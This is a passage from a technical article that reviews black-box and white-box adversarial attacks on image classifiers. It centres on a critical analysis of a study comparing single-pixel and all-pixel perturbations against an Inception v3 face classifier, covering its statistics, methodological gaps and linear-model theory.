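2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose one sign at random and apply it to the whole square, again at the maximum.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new square if it narrows the gap between the true class and its strongest rival, and otherwise restore what was there before.
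4. Repeat with squares that get smaller over time, and stop when the classifier returns a wrong class.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, which would be about 40 by 40 pixels on a face image of 168 by 192 pixels. Squares work better than scattered pixels because the small grid of weights in a convolutional layer can fit entirely inside a square, so all the changes under the grid push in the same direction. On ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

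The stripes alone often fool the classifier. On VGG16, with a maximum change of about 13, the median number of queries was 1, so at least half of the successful attacks worked on the first image. The median was 11 on ResNet-50 and 24 on Inception v3.

### How much of the permitted change do the attacks use?

Researchers usually set a maximum size for the perturbation, often called its budget. NES, Bandits and SimBA start from the original image and add small changes until the classifier fails, so on easy images they stop well short of the limit. Square Attack also stops at the first success, but every image it submits is already close to the limit, so stopping early reduces the number of queries without making the change smaller.

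In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) adapted all four attacks to verification. The attacks pushed the embeddings of two photographs of the same person apart, past the matching threshold. The sizes in the table are L2 norms on the study's own scale.

| Attack | Average size with a limit of 12 | Average size with a limit of 20 | Average queries with a limit of 20 |
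| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 4.7 | 5.9 | 2,302 |
| Bandits | 5.0 | 6.7 | 1,674 |
| SimBA | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4,286 |
| Square Attack | 8.5 | 15.0 | 1,121 |

Raising the limit from 12 to 20 made the average NES perturbation about a quarter larger and the average Square Attack perturbation about three quarters larger. At the higher limit, Square Attack used the fewest queries but made by far the largest changes. Its averages are below the limit, and clipping probably explains part of the gap. Pictures made with the same limit of 20 therefore differ greatly between methods, which affects whether people notice the attack.

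### What can an attacker do with the weights?

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient exactly, without any queries. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class and θ the classifier's weights. J is the cost, a measure of the classifier's error that training tries to reduce, and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative at each pixel. The attack then raises or lowers every pixel's value by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

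Apart from clipping, a checkerboard of changes of size ε has the same L0, L2 and L-infinity norms as the all-pixel attack. Only the arrangement of the signs differs, but this can greatly change the effect on the classifier. For example, a simplified classifier with four pixels might have an error that changes by 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4 for each unit added to the respective pixels.

| Signs | Change in error when each pixel changes by 10 |
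| --- | --- |
| Uniform shift: +, +, +, + | 10 × (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.4) = 0 |
| Alternating: +, −, +, − | 10 × (0.2 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.4) = 2 |
| Gradient signs: +, +, −, − | 10 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 10 |

Random signs would change the error by 0 on average, and only one of the 16 possible combinations reaches 10. With thousands of pixels, the chance of picking the best combination at random is almost zero.

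In one demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by changing each pixel value by 1. On MNIST digits, they allowed changes of about 64, and a network with no special protection misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. A change of 64 is less drastic on MNIST than it sounds, because nearly all the pixels are black or white and people can still read the digits easily.

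A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. White-box access doesn't guarantee the best attack, because some classifiers' gradients point in unhelpful directions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one such MNIST classifier at an L2 limit of about 640. After 100 runs of PGD from different starting points, the classifier still classified 36.0% of images correctly. A single run of Square Attack reduced that to 2.4%.

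### Noise or a weakness?

A fixed pattern, such as a checkerboard, mainly tests how much noise a classifier can tolerate, while a guided attack, such as NES, searches for the particular changes that the classifier handles worst. A classifier that withstands a checkerboard may therefore still fail against an NES attack with much smaller changes.

Goodfellow and colleagues have experimental evidence that random noise rarely resembles the worst case. They tested whether training networks on noisy digits would protect the networks from the fast gradient sign method. A network trained with random changes of plus or minus 64 still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, barely better than the 89.4% without such training. Training on images made with the attack itself reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

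The distinction isn't absolute, because a fixed pattern may happen to match a weakness that many classifiers share. For example, Square Attack starts with stripes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues chose because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to them. On VGG16, the stripes often worked without any further search. The missing sign layout in the face experiment therefore matters, since stripes and a checkerboard could affect the classifier differently. The stripes in Square Attack have random signs, though, so its results don't show how well strictly alternating stripes would work.

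### Transfer from a substitute model

For a transfer attack, the attacker needs a substitute model on which to calculate gradients. If no suitable one already exists, the attacker can send the target a set of images, record its outputs and train a substitute to reproduce them. Training takes many queries, but the attacker only has to do it once, so the average number of queries per attacked image falls as the number of attacked images grows.

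Transfer works, but much less reliably than a direct attack. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits using their specially trained network, then tested them on the ordinary one. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% of the digits perturbed using the ordinary network itself. Transfer is even less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack by Liu and others on Clarifai, a commercial image service. The attack built its images using several substitute networks at once, without querying Clarifai, and only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

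Alparslan and colleagues also tried a transfer attack on faces. They used the fast gradient sign method to alter images against a different model, then submitted those images to their own classifier. Its confidence fell less than in their other attacks, though they give no figure. They used only one substitute model, with settings from someone else's study, so the result is weak evidence of what a better-matched substitute could achieve.

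### How many queries does each method need?

The figures below come from ImageNet tests that used different limits on the size of the change, so they show rough scale, not a ranking. They are for untargeted attacks unless marked as targeted.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Queries per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform shift, random noise or checkerboard | Nothing | 0 |
| Transfer from an existing model | A similar model | 0 |
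| Fast gradient sign method | The weights | 0 |
| Square Attack on ResNet-50 | Scores | 73 on average |
| Bandits on Inception v3 | Scores | 1,117 on average |
| SimBA-DCT on ResNet-50 | Scores | 1,283 on average |
| NES on Inception v3 | Scores | 1,735 on average |
| NES on Inception v3, targeted | Scores | 11,550 (median) |
| Three label-only attacks listed by Guo and colleagues | Labels | 30,000 to 123,407 on average |
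| NES on Inception v3, targeted | Labels | 2.7 million (median) |

Working from labels alone takes so many more queries because the attacker has to construct a score from them. In the NES version, the attacker starts from a photograph of the target class and gradually blends in the original picture. At each stage, they score an image by adding slight random noise to it 50 times and counting how often the classifier still returns the target label. A single gradient estimate uses the scores of 50 noisy images, so it takes 2,500 queries.

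A face classifier that returns only a name would therefore be much harder to attack through queries, but a checkerboard would work as well as before. The zero in the table does not count any queries used to find the right size of change.

### Query attacks in recent work

The older methods are still used as benchmarks. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes SimBA as a strong baseline among black-box attacks. Newer attacks combine queries with transfer. GreedyPixel, for example, ranks pixels on a substitute model before querying the target. In the paper introducing GreedyPixel, Wang and colleagues argue that query-only attacks improve slowly on large images, while transfer-only attacks can't adapt when the substitute differs from the target.

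They also found that the best substitute model for ranking pixels was one trained to resist attacks. Its ranking worked better than an ordinary model's ranking or a random order. They suggest that such models respond more to edges and textures that matter for recognising the object and less to accidental background details.

The ranking matters because working through a whole image takes many queries. One full pass over a CIFAR-10 thumbnail takes 8,192. A greyscale face of 168 by 192 pixels would take 64,512, even though each pixel has only two options, up or down. An attacker who wants to change every pixel of a portrait with few queries therefore has to change many pixels at once, as NES, Bandits, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack do.

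## What happened when both were tried on the same faces?

Alparslan and colleagues ran seven attacks on photographs of 38 people. Three change one or two pixels, three change every pixel, and one combines the two.

### The faces and the classifier

The photographs come from Extended Yale B, a collection for studying how lighting affects face recognition. Its home page, *The Extended Yale Face Database B*, describes pictures of 28 people in nine poses under 64 lighting conditions, extending an earlier collection of ten people. The experiment used a cropped greyscale version, whose makers aligned the faces by hand and resized them to 168 by 192 pixels.

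Alparslan and colleagues count 2,470 images, exactly 65 per person. *Extended Yale B Database*, a catalogue entry for the cropped version, lists 2,414, or about 64 per person. The corrupted files mentioned on the home page may explain some of the difference, which is too small to affect the results much.

The classifier was Inception v3, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. Alparslan and colleagues retrained it to identify the 38 people, and they cite a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. An earlier edition of that tutorial, *How to Retrain Inception's Final Layer for New Categories*, describes replacing the network's last layer and training only the new layer on the new categories. If Alparslan and colleagues did this, only the last layer, which maps visual features to names, was trained on faces. The network would have learned the features themselves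 from photographs of objects and animals, so any weakness in them would have little to do with faces.

The tutorial recommends at least 100 photographs per category, taken in situations as varied as possible. Extended Yale B has about two thirds as many per person, and its cropped photographs all show the face from the front.

Alparslan and colleagues report a test accuracy of 82.5% "on the training dataset", which is confusing because test accuracy normally comes from images that the network did not train on. The figure probably comes from the final test in the tutorial's program, which takes a single folder of images and by default trains on 80% of them, uses 10% to monitor progress and keeps the last 10% for that test.

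Alparslan and colleagues attacked one evenly lit photograph of each person. The classifier had named all 38 correctly beforehand, so every wrong name after an attack was a new error. These photographs were probably easier to classify than average. A classifier that is right 82.5% of the time would name 38 randomly chosen photographs correctly less than once in 1,000 attempts (0.825³⁸ ≈ 0.0007), and the collection also includes very dark photographs.

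### The seven attacks

To choose which pixel to change, Alparslan and colleagues divided each photograph into 56 squares of 24 by 24 pixels, seven across and eight down. They picked one random pixel in each square, shifted its value by 128 and measured the classifier's confidence in the true person. They tested each of the 56 changes separately and kept the one that lowered confidence most.

A shift of 128 is about half the brightness scale. Values that pass the top start again from the bottom, so every pixel moves by about the same amount, whatever its starting value.

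The table defines the attacks. The last column counts the altered images that the attacker has to submit before choosing the final one.

| Attack | What it changes | Trial images per face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The best pixel of 56, by 128 | 56 |
| B | The best two pixels of the same 56, each by 128 | 56 |
| C | The best pixel of 56, then the best of another 56 on the altered image, each by 128 | 112 |
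| D | Every pixel, by a random amount from 30 to 60, alternately up and down | 0 |
| E | Every pixel, by a random amount from 60 to 90, alternately up and down | 0 |
| F | Every pixel, by a random amount from 120 to 150, alternately up and down | 0 |
| G | Every pixel as in D, then two more changes as in B | 56 |

Only attack A is strictly a single-pixel attack. Attacks B and C both change two pixels but choose the second one differently. B takes the second-best pixel from the original search, without checking how well the two changes work together. C searches greedily, making the first change before looking for the second pixel.

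### The results

Alparslan and colleagues give the misclassification rates only as percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number of images out of 38. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Attack | Average confidence reduction | Wrong names out of 38 | Misclassification rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16.2% | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| B | 25.7% | 1 | 2.6% | 0.5% to 13% |
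| C | 28.7% | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| D | 65.9% | 17 | 44.7% | 30% to 60% |
| E | 74.6% | 25 | 65.8% | 50% to 79% |
| F | 84.2% | 31 | 81.6% | 67% to 91% |
| G | 72.0% | 23 | 60.5% | 45% to 74% |

The three attacks that changed one or two pixels lowered confidence noticeably but together produced only one wrong name, while even the mildest all-pixel attack produced 17.

A larger average drop in confidence did not always come with more wrong names. Attack C lowered confidence slightly more than attack B on average but changed no names, while B changed one. Between D and E, the average confidence reduction rose by only 8.7 percentage points, but the number of wrong names rose by nearly half. By then, another person's probability was presumably close to overtaking the true person's for many faces.

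This may also explain why changing two pixels did more in attack G than in attack B. Changing two pixels produced one wrong name on the unaltered photographs. After the changes of attack D, it raised the number of wrong names from 17 to 23, although the average confidence reduction rose by only about 6 points. The paper does not make clear whether G reused the images from D. If G used new random amounts instead, some of the six extra errors could be due to chance. Attack E achieved slightly more than G without any search, by making the changes larger.

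### How far can 38 images be trusted?

The intervals in the table use a method known as the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate and n the number of images, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For attack F, p is 31/38, or 0.816. The formula gives 0.787 ± 0.121, which is about 67% to 91%. If someone repeated the experiment many times with new sets of 38 similar photographs, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

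The more familiar textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives misleading intervals here. For attack A, the interval is 0% to 0%, which would mean that 38 photographs had proved the attack never works. For attack B, it is −2.5% to 7.7%, though a success rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this formula for small tests of language models, and the same arithmetic applies to any test with yes-or-no outcomes. In their simulations, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 data points. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative.

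The intervals for D and E overlap, as do those for E and F. This doesn't settle whether one attack is stronger, because all the attacks used the same photographs. McNemar's test, a more sensitive method, uses only the photographs on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. If the two attacks were equally strong, each would succeed on about half of those photographs.

The paper does not list which photographs each attack succeeded on, but the totals limit the possibilities. In the least favourable case for F, it succeeded on 21 photographs where D failed and failed on seven where D succeeded. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so F was very probably stronger than D. For D and E, the corresponding probability is between 0.8% and 23%, depending on which photographs each succeeded on. The difference between attacks on one or two pixels and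 attacks on all pixels is much clearer. Even in the least favourable case, a gap at least as large as the one between B and D would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 times.

A list of outcomes for each photograph would have removed the uncertainty about D and E. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend comparing attacks example by example, partly for this reason. Their checklist is for people testing defences, but much of it applies equally to testing attacks.

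These calculations don't cover other classifiers, other collections of faces, or variation between runs. Alparslan and colleagues write that attack B changed one name "in the test runs for which results are shown", which suggests that they ran the attacks more than once. They don't say how much the results varied, although every attack includes random choices.

### One face under three attacks

Alparslan and colleagues show what happened to one photograph, of the person they call person 35.

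| Version of the photograph | Confidence in person 35 | Confidence reduction | Name returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 0.625 | – | Correct |
| Attack C | 0.444 | 29% | Correct |
| Attack D | 0.344 | 45% | Correct |
| Attack F | 0.0423 | 93% | Wrong |

The classifier gave person 35, the correct match, a probability above 0.5 for the unaltered photograph, so no one else could have ranked higher. Attack C changed two pixels and lowered that probability to 0.5 or less, but person 35 still ranked first. Under attack D, person 35 had a probability of 0.344, and the other 37 people shared the remaining 0.656. The name stayed correct because none of those 37 people individually had a probability above 0.344.

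Attack F reduced the classifier's confidence in person 35 to about 0.042, so another person could rank first even with a low score. That was still above 0.026, the level below which the classifier must name someone else. The other 37 people shared about 0.958, so an even split would have given each of them only 0.026 and left person 35 in first place. At least one of them must have had considerably more than an even share.

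Person 35 is a reasonable example but not an average one. The classifier's confidence fell by almost exactly the average amount under attack C, about 21 points less than average under D and 9 points more under F. Its confidence started at 0.625, so it was not especially sure of every face before the attacks, even though it named them all correctly.

### Why did some people resist the attack?

The effect of attack D varied widely between people, which the average does not show. Confidence fell by at least 70% for almost half of them but hardly at all for two. Alparslan and colleagues suggest two explanations but do not test them.

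The people who were hardest to misclassify appeared to belong to minority groups within the database. Alparslan and colleagues suspect that a classifier trained on a larger and more diverse set of faces might have been easier to fool in these cases. This is plausible, because when someone looks unlike everyone else the classifier can name, no other person's score is close to theirs. But that would mainly explain why the classifier still identified them correctly, and its confidence in the two people who resisted attack D also barely fell. Alparslan and colleagues give no breakdown of the groups, so a reader can't check whether the pattern holds for all 38 people.

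Their other explanation is that people with a smaller area around the eyes were less exposed to the attacks. They report that the attacks worked better on people with a larger area, but give no measurements and no figure for the strength of the correlation. The argument is also hard to follow, since attack D changes every pixel in the photograph. With 38 people and many facial features, some feature is likely to match the results by chance.

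Each person appears in only one test photograph, so the resistance could just as well come from something about that picture, such as its contrast or the classifier's initial confidence, as from the person's face. Attacking several photographs of each person, none of them used in training, would help to separate these explanations. If the same two people resisted every time, it would make sense to look for a reason in their faces.

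### The gradient-based attack

Alparslan and colleagues also used the fast gradient sign method, the one-step white-box attack. In an appendix, they show it working on photographs of person 1 and person 7. They calculated the pattern of changes from the model's gradients and looked for the smallest multiplier that made the classifier return a wrong name. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals.

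As a transfer attack, the same method lowered confidence less than their other attacks did.

Two points from Carlini and colleagues' checklist make this weak result less surprising. First, the fast gradient sign method was proposed to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to be a strong attack. Second, for transfer attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute model as similar as possible to the target, and altered images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. The method in the appendix stops at the smallest change that produces an error, so its images barely cross the decision boundary. If Alparslan and colleagues prepared the transferred images in the same way, even a slightly different model could easily classify them correctly.

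### How thorough was the single-pixel search?

Each search tried one new value for each of 56 pixels, out of 32,256 (0.17%). A photograph of this size allows 8.2 million possible single-pixel attacks, so each search tested only 56 of them. Alparslan and colleagues say they lacked time for a fuller search, which they expect would do substantially better.

A search of 56 random pixels has about a 94% chance of including at least one of the most damaging 5%, but only about a 43% chance of including one of the most damaging 1%. For the most damaging pixel in 10,000, the chance is about 0.6%. The search was therefore likely to find a fairly damaging pixel but unlikely to find an exceptionally damaging one, which is probably what it takes to change the name with a single pixel.

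Attack A's zero does not show that one pixel can't change the name a classifier gives a face. Su and colleagues changed the class of 16% of their ImageNet photographs with one pixel, using up to 40,000 queries per image, about 700 times as many as attack A. Their images and networks were also different, so their figure does not predict how often a longer search would succeed on faces.

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether a search has run long enough by doubling its length and seeing whether the results improve. Attack C uses 112 trials instead of 56, but the second half go to finding a second pixel, so it can't show whether attack A would have found a better first one with more trials. Choosing the best single pixel out of 112 would have shown that.

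The experiment also lacks a control with random pixels. The 16.2% confidence reduction for attack A is the average for the best of 56 changes in each search, which will usually be larger than the effect of a typical change. If shifting a typical pixel by 128 lowered confidence by, say, 10%, the classifier would be fragile almost everywhere and the search would add little. If it had no effect, a few positions would matter a great deal. Alparslan and colleagues must have had the data to distinguish these cases, since they read the confidence for all 56 pixels, but they report only the effect of the chosen ones. They found no consistent pattern in where the chosen pixels lay on the face, but this is hard to interpret because each search tried so few positions.

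From attacks B and C, the researchers tentatively suggest that changing more pixels, while being less selective about which ones, could be more effective and take less searching. The comparison supports the claim about searching, since the second search in C took another 56 trials and gained only 3 percentage points over B. It doesn't show that changing more pixels is more effective, because both attacks change two.

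Comparing A and C shows more about the effect of a second pixel. If each of two pixels removed 16.2% of the remaining confidence, together they would remove 1 − 0.838², or about 30%. Attack C removed 28.7%, so its second pixel was nearly as effective as its first. This result doesn't show how long the pattern would continue with more pixels.

### What did the network receive?

Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so the program has to enlarge the face photographs first. In Kuprel's discussion thread *Retrain.py* (2016), the TensorFlow engineer Pete Warden explains that the released version of the network decodes a JPEG file and then rescales the picture with ResizeBilinear. ResizeBilinear calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of up to four neighbouring ones.

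Averaging spreads a single changed pixel into a soft spot several pixels wide, but it partly cancels out a checkerboard, because neighbouring changes have opposite signs. A new pixel that falls exactly halfway between one pixel raised by 45 and another lowered by 45 does not change. On average across the whole image, the changes in a true checkerboard shrink to about a quarter of their original size, from 45 to about 11. Changes in vertical stripes shrink only to about half, because neighbours in the same column have the same sign and don't cancel.

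If the face classifier used this step, the network received a much weaker pattern than the ranges for attacks D, E and F suggest. It would also matter more whether the program produced a checkerboard or stripes, which is unclear from the description. If Alparslan and colleagues saved the attacked photographs as JPEGs, compression could have altered the pattern again. The results still show what happens when someone submits photographs with these changes, but they are a less useful measure of how much change the network itself can tolerate.

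### How large a change does it take?

Alparslan and colleagues see their results as a tentative guide to how large a perturbation an attacker needs. Attacks D, E and F pass one of Carlini and colleagues' basic checks, that larger changes should produce more errors. Carlini and colleagues also suggest increasing the size until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which for 38 people would be one correct name, or 2.6%. Under attack F, the classifier still named seven people correctly.

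A success rate at one size of change is hard to compare with results from other studies. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends a curve that shows accuracy at every size. The 38 faces provide four points on such a curve. Accuracy was 100% with no change, 55% at an average change of 45 (attack D), 34% at 75 (E) and 18% at 135 (F). On a straight line between the points for D and E, half the faces get a wrong name at an average change of about 53.

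This doesn't fit the preliminary trials, in which Alparslan and colleagues increased the size of the change step by step until the classifier made an error. The classifier misidentified about half of the images at a change of 30 or less, but others only when the change was above 120. Attack D changes every pixel by at least 30, so one would expect it to succeed on more than half of the photographs, but it succeeded on 17 of 38.

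The most likely reason is that the trials made many attempts per photograph and recorded the first one that worked. Suppose a photograph gets a wrong name at a change of 20 but the correct name again at 45, because the larger change has also weakened the rival. This counts as a success at 20 in the trials, but attack D never tries 20 and would probably fail on this photograph. An attack that could choose any size up to 60 would do at least as well as one restricted to sizes up to 30.

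The attacks may also have differed in kind. In D, the size of the change varies at random from pixel to pixel. Alparslan and colleagues expected this to lower confidence further, but their final results include no fixed-size attack for comparison. The trials also included uniform shifts, and the classifier may be more sensitive to overall brightness changes than to random variation between pixels. Finally, "about half" of 38 is 19, only two more than 17, so chance could hide part of any real difference between the sizes.

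The size needed to mislead the classifier on half of the faces could therefore be around 30 or around 50, depending on whether the attacker can try several sizes. Trying several sizes requires querying the classifier, which gives up the main advantage of an all-pixel attack with a fixed pattern.

### Errors in the paper

The paper contains several slips that could confuse anyone who tries to repeat the experiment.

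- The formula for confidence reduction has a multiplication sign where it needs a minus sign. As printed, it reduces to the confidence after the attack. For person 35 under attack D, it gives 0.344 instead of 0.45, and a perfect attack would score 0.
- The all-pixel attacks have labels such as "30 < L2 < 60", which give the size of the change to each pixel, not the L2 norm.
- In the description of attack G, the two-pixel step has the label "L2 = 2", where the number of changed pixels, L0, is meant. Attack A has the label L0 = 0, although it changes one pixel.
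- Attack C appears as "Change 1 Best Pixel" with two iterations, but the finished image has two changed pixels.
- The rule for values that pass the top of the scale uses 255 where it should use 256. As a result, pixels that start at 127 or above fall by 127 instead of 128.
- One sentence credits attack F with the 72.0% confidence reduction that belongs to attack G.
- The confidence reduction for attack D is 65.9% in the results table and 65.8% in the text. The abstract gives about 15% for the single-pixel attacks, while the table has 16.2% for attack A.

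The mistaken labels matter most for comparisons with other research. Someone who took "L2 between 30 and 60" literally would conclude that attack D made a smaller change than altering one pixel by 128, when its L2 norm was actually at least 42 times as large. The other errors have little effect on the results, and the misclassification rates are the same in the table and the text.

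## Why does changing every pixel do more damage?

The all-pixel attacks on the 38 faces did more damage partly because they were far larger. The table shows their sizes before clipping, calculated from the pixel changes that Alparslan and colleagues describe.

| Attack | Pixels changed | L2 | Largest single change | Sum of all changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| B and C | 2 | 181 | 128 | 256 |
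| D | 32,256 | about 8,230 | 60 | about 1.45 million |
| E | 32,256 | about 13,560 | 90 | about 2.42 million |
| F | 32,256 | about 24,300 | 150 | about 4.35 million |

For attack D, the average square of a number drawn evenly from 30 to 60 is 2,100, so the L2 norm is √(32,256 × 2,100), or about 8,230. Changing every pixel by 45.8 would give the same norm.

Attack D has 64 times the L2 norm of attack A, and attack F has 190 times. An all-pixel attack with the same L2 norm as attack A could change each pixel by only about 0.7 of a grey level. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the attacker would instead change about half of the pixels (16,384) by one level each. No single-pixel attack can match attack D's L2 norm, because a pixel can change by 255 at most. Matching it would take about 4,130 pixels, each shifted by 128.

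The experiment therefore compared a small change in one place with a much larger change everywhere, so it can't show whether spreading a change of a given size over the image does more damage than concentrating it.

### What a linear model predicts

A simple model helps to separate the two effects. Suppose the classifier chooses between the true person and one rival, and the true person's lead is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

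lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The rival wins when the lead falls below 0. If the attacker changes each pixel i by dᵢ, the lead changes by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ. How much that comes to depends on the attack:

- Changing pixel i by 128 moves the lead by 128 × |wᵢ|.
- An unaligned pattern, whose signs have nothing to do with the signs of the weights, typically moves the lead by 45.8 × √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) at the size of attack D. Some pixels raise the lead and others lower it, so most of the changes cancel out.
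- An aligned pattern, in which every pixel changes in the direction that lowers the lead, moves it by |d₁||w₁| + … + |dₙ||wₙ|. Nothing cancels out.

The fast gradient sign method produces an aligned pattern. A checkerboard is unaligned unless it matches the weights by luck.

The table shows the results if every weight has a size of 1.

| Perturbation | Change in the lead at the sizes used | Change in the lead if L2 is 128 |
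| --- | --- | --- |
| One pixel | 128 | 128 |
| Every pixel, unaligned | about 8,230 | 128 |
| Every pixel, aligned | about 1.45 million | about 23,000 |

At the same L2 norm, spreading the change over the whole image does more damage only if the attacker also gets the signs right. In this model, the checkerboard does 64 times as much damage as the single-pixel change because its L2 norm is 64 times as large.

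Assuming equal weights understates the damage from the single-pixel attack, which searches for a pixel with a large weight. If the weights follow a bell curve, the best of 56 random pixels has a weight about 2.3 times the typical size. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a factor of roughly √(2 ln n) for the best of all n pixels, which is about 4.6 on a face image. Attack D would still move the lead about 28 times as much as the best of 56 pixels and 14 times as much as the best pixel overall. But if both attacks had the same L2 norm, the single-pixel attack would do 2.3 or 4.6 times as much damage.

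Changing even a few pixels can do a lot of damage if each one is shifted in the right direction. With equal weights, shifting 64 pixels by 128 in the right direction does as much as attack D typically does with all 32,256. The search in attack A already finds such directions, because each of its 56 trials tests whether one change lowers confidence. About half of the changes should lower it. Making those roughly 28 changes together would move the lead by about 3,580, compared with 128 for one pixel, without further trials. Alparslan and colleagues never combined more than two changes.

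### Which attack is smaller?

In a linear model, the smallest successful attack depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. If four pixels have weights of 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4, and the lead is 10, the attacker can erase the lead by changing every pixel by 10, because the sizes of the weights add up to 1. The attacker can also erase it by changing only the last pixel, by 10 / 0.4 = 25.

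The all-pixel attack has the smaller maximum change (10 instead of 25), but the single-pixel attack has the smaller total (25 instead of 40). Franceschi and colleagues prove the general rule:

smallest possible maximum change = lead / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

smallest possible total change = lead / (largest |wᵢ|)

An attacker who wants to keep the change to each pixel small should therefore change all of them, while one who wants to keep the total change small should change only the pixel with the largest weight. If the attacker limits the L2 norm of the change instead, the best attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight.

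### Why does an unaligned pattern produce so many errors?

With only two people on the list, an unaligned change is as likely to increase the true person's lead as to reduce it. Even a very large unaligned change would make the classifier give the wrong name for only about half of the images, whereas Attack F did so for 31 of the 38 faces.

The length of the list can explain the difference. The true person has a separate lead over each of 37 rivals, and losing any one lead produces a wrong name. Suppose all 37 leads are equal and a wrong name requires a shift of two standard deviations. The chance that a particular rival gains that much is about 2.3%. If the leads move independently, the chance that at least one rival does is 1 − 0.977³⁷, or about 57%. This figure is only an illustration, because a change in the true person's score affects all the leads at once. If a perturbation were large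 enough to scramble the scores completely, the true person would come first about once in 38 attempts, an error rate of about 97%.

### How far can the linear model be trusted?

A real network is not linear, because it typically sets negative values to 0 between its layers. The effect of changing a pixel therefore depends on the rest of the picture. The linear model still works well for very small changes. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the average size of a network's gradients predicted almost exactly how vulnerable it was. But their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of the brightness scale, or about 1.3 grey levels. Attack D changes each pixel by at least 30 grey levels, so the gradient at the original photograph may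 say little about its effect.

A checkerboard may also do less or more damage than random noise, depending on how it lines up with the weights. Neighbouring pixels often have similar weights, and a checkerboard pushes neighbours in opposite directions. If two neighbours have weights of 1.0 and 0.9, raising one by 45 and lowering the other by 45 moves the lead by only 4.5. With random signs, the same changes would typically move it by about 61. But some filters in a network may respond strongly to fine grain, with weights that alternate in sign. A checkerboard could line up with those filters and do far more damage than random noise.

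In the face results, the fixed checkerboard probably had a real effect. Every change in attack D consists of a fixed part of 45 and a random part of up to 15 in either direction. Attacks E and F have fixed parts of 75 and 135, but their random part is the same size, because each range is 30 wide. The random part alone has an L2 norm of about 1,560, which is 12 times that of attack A. If the fixed checkerboard had cancelled out completely, attacks D, E and F should have done about equal damage, but the number of wrong names rose from 17 to 25 and then 31.

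That conclusion depends on how the program handled pixel values below 0 or above 255. Larger changes push more pixels out of this range, and both clipping and wrapping around break up the regular pattern. Some of the extra damage in attack F could come from this. Comparing the checkerboard with changes of the same size but with random signs would have shown how much the pattern contributes.

### Random, semi-random and worst-case changes

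Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculated how much larger a random perturbation must be than a worst-case one to change a classifier's output. The decision boundary is the set of images for which the classifier's top two classes are tied. Let r be the L2 distance from a photograph to the nearest point on that boundary. A worst-case perturbation moves the photograph straight to that point, so its size is r.

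A perturbation in a random direction mostly moves alongside the boundary. In an image with d pixel values, it needs a size of about √d × r. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already studied random and worst-case noise for linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues extended the theory to nonlinear ones and added a case in between, which they call semi-random. Here the attacker has m random patterns and can mix them in any proportions to get the best result. The size needed is then about

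√(d/m) × r

For a face image of 32,256 pixels, this gives the following sizes.

| Number of random patterns the attacker can mix | Size needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 180 × r |
| 10 | 57 × r |
| 323 (1% of d) | 10 × r |
| 32,256 | r |

If an attacker can choose the perturbation in just 1% of the dimensions, the required size falls by a factor of 18. This helps to explain why a rough estimate of the gradient is enough for attacks such as NES.

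Fawzi and colleagues tested the rule on four combinations of network and dataset, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. They varied m from d down to d/100. On average, the attack needed a change between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted size.

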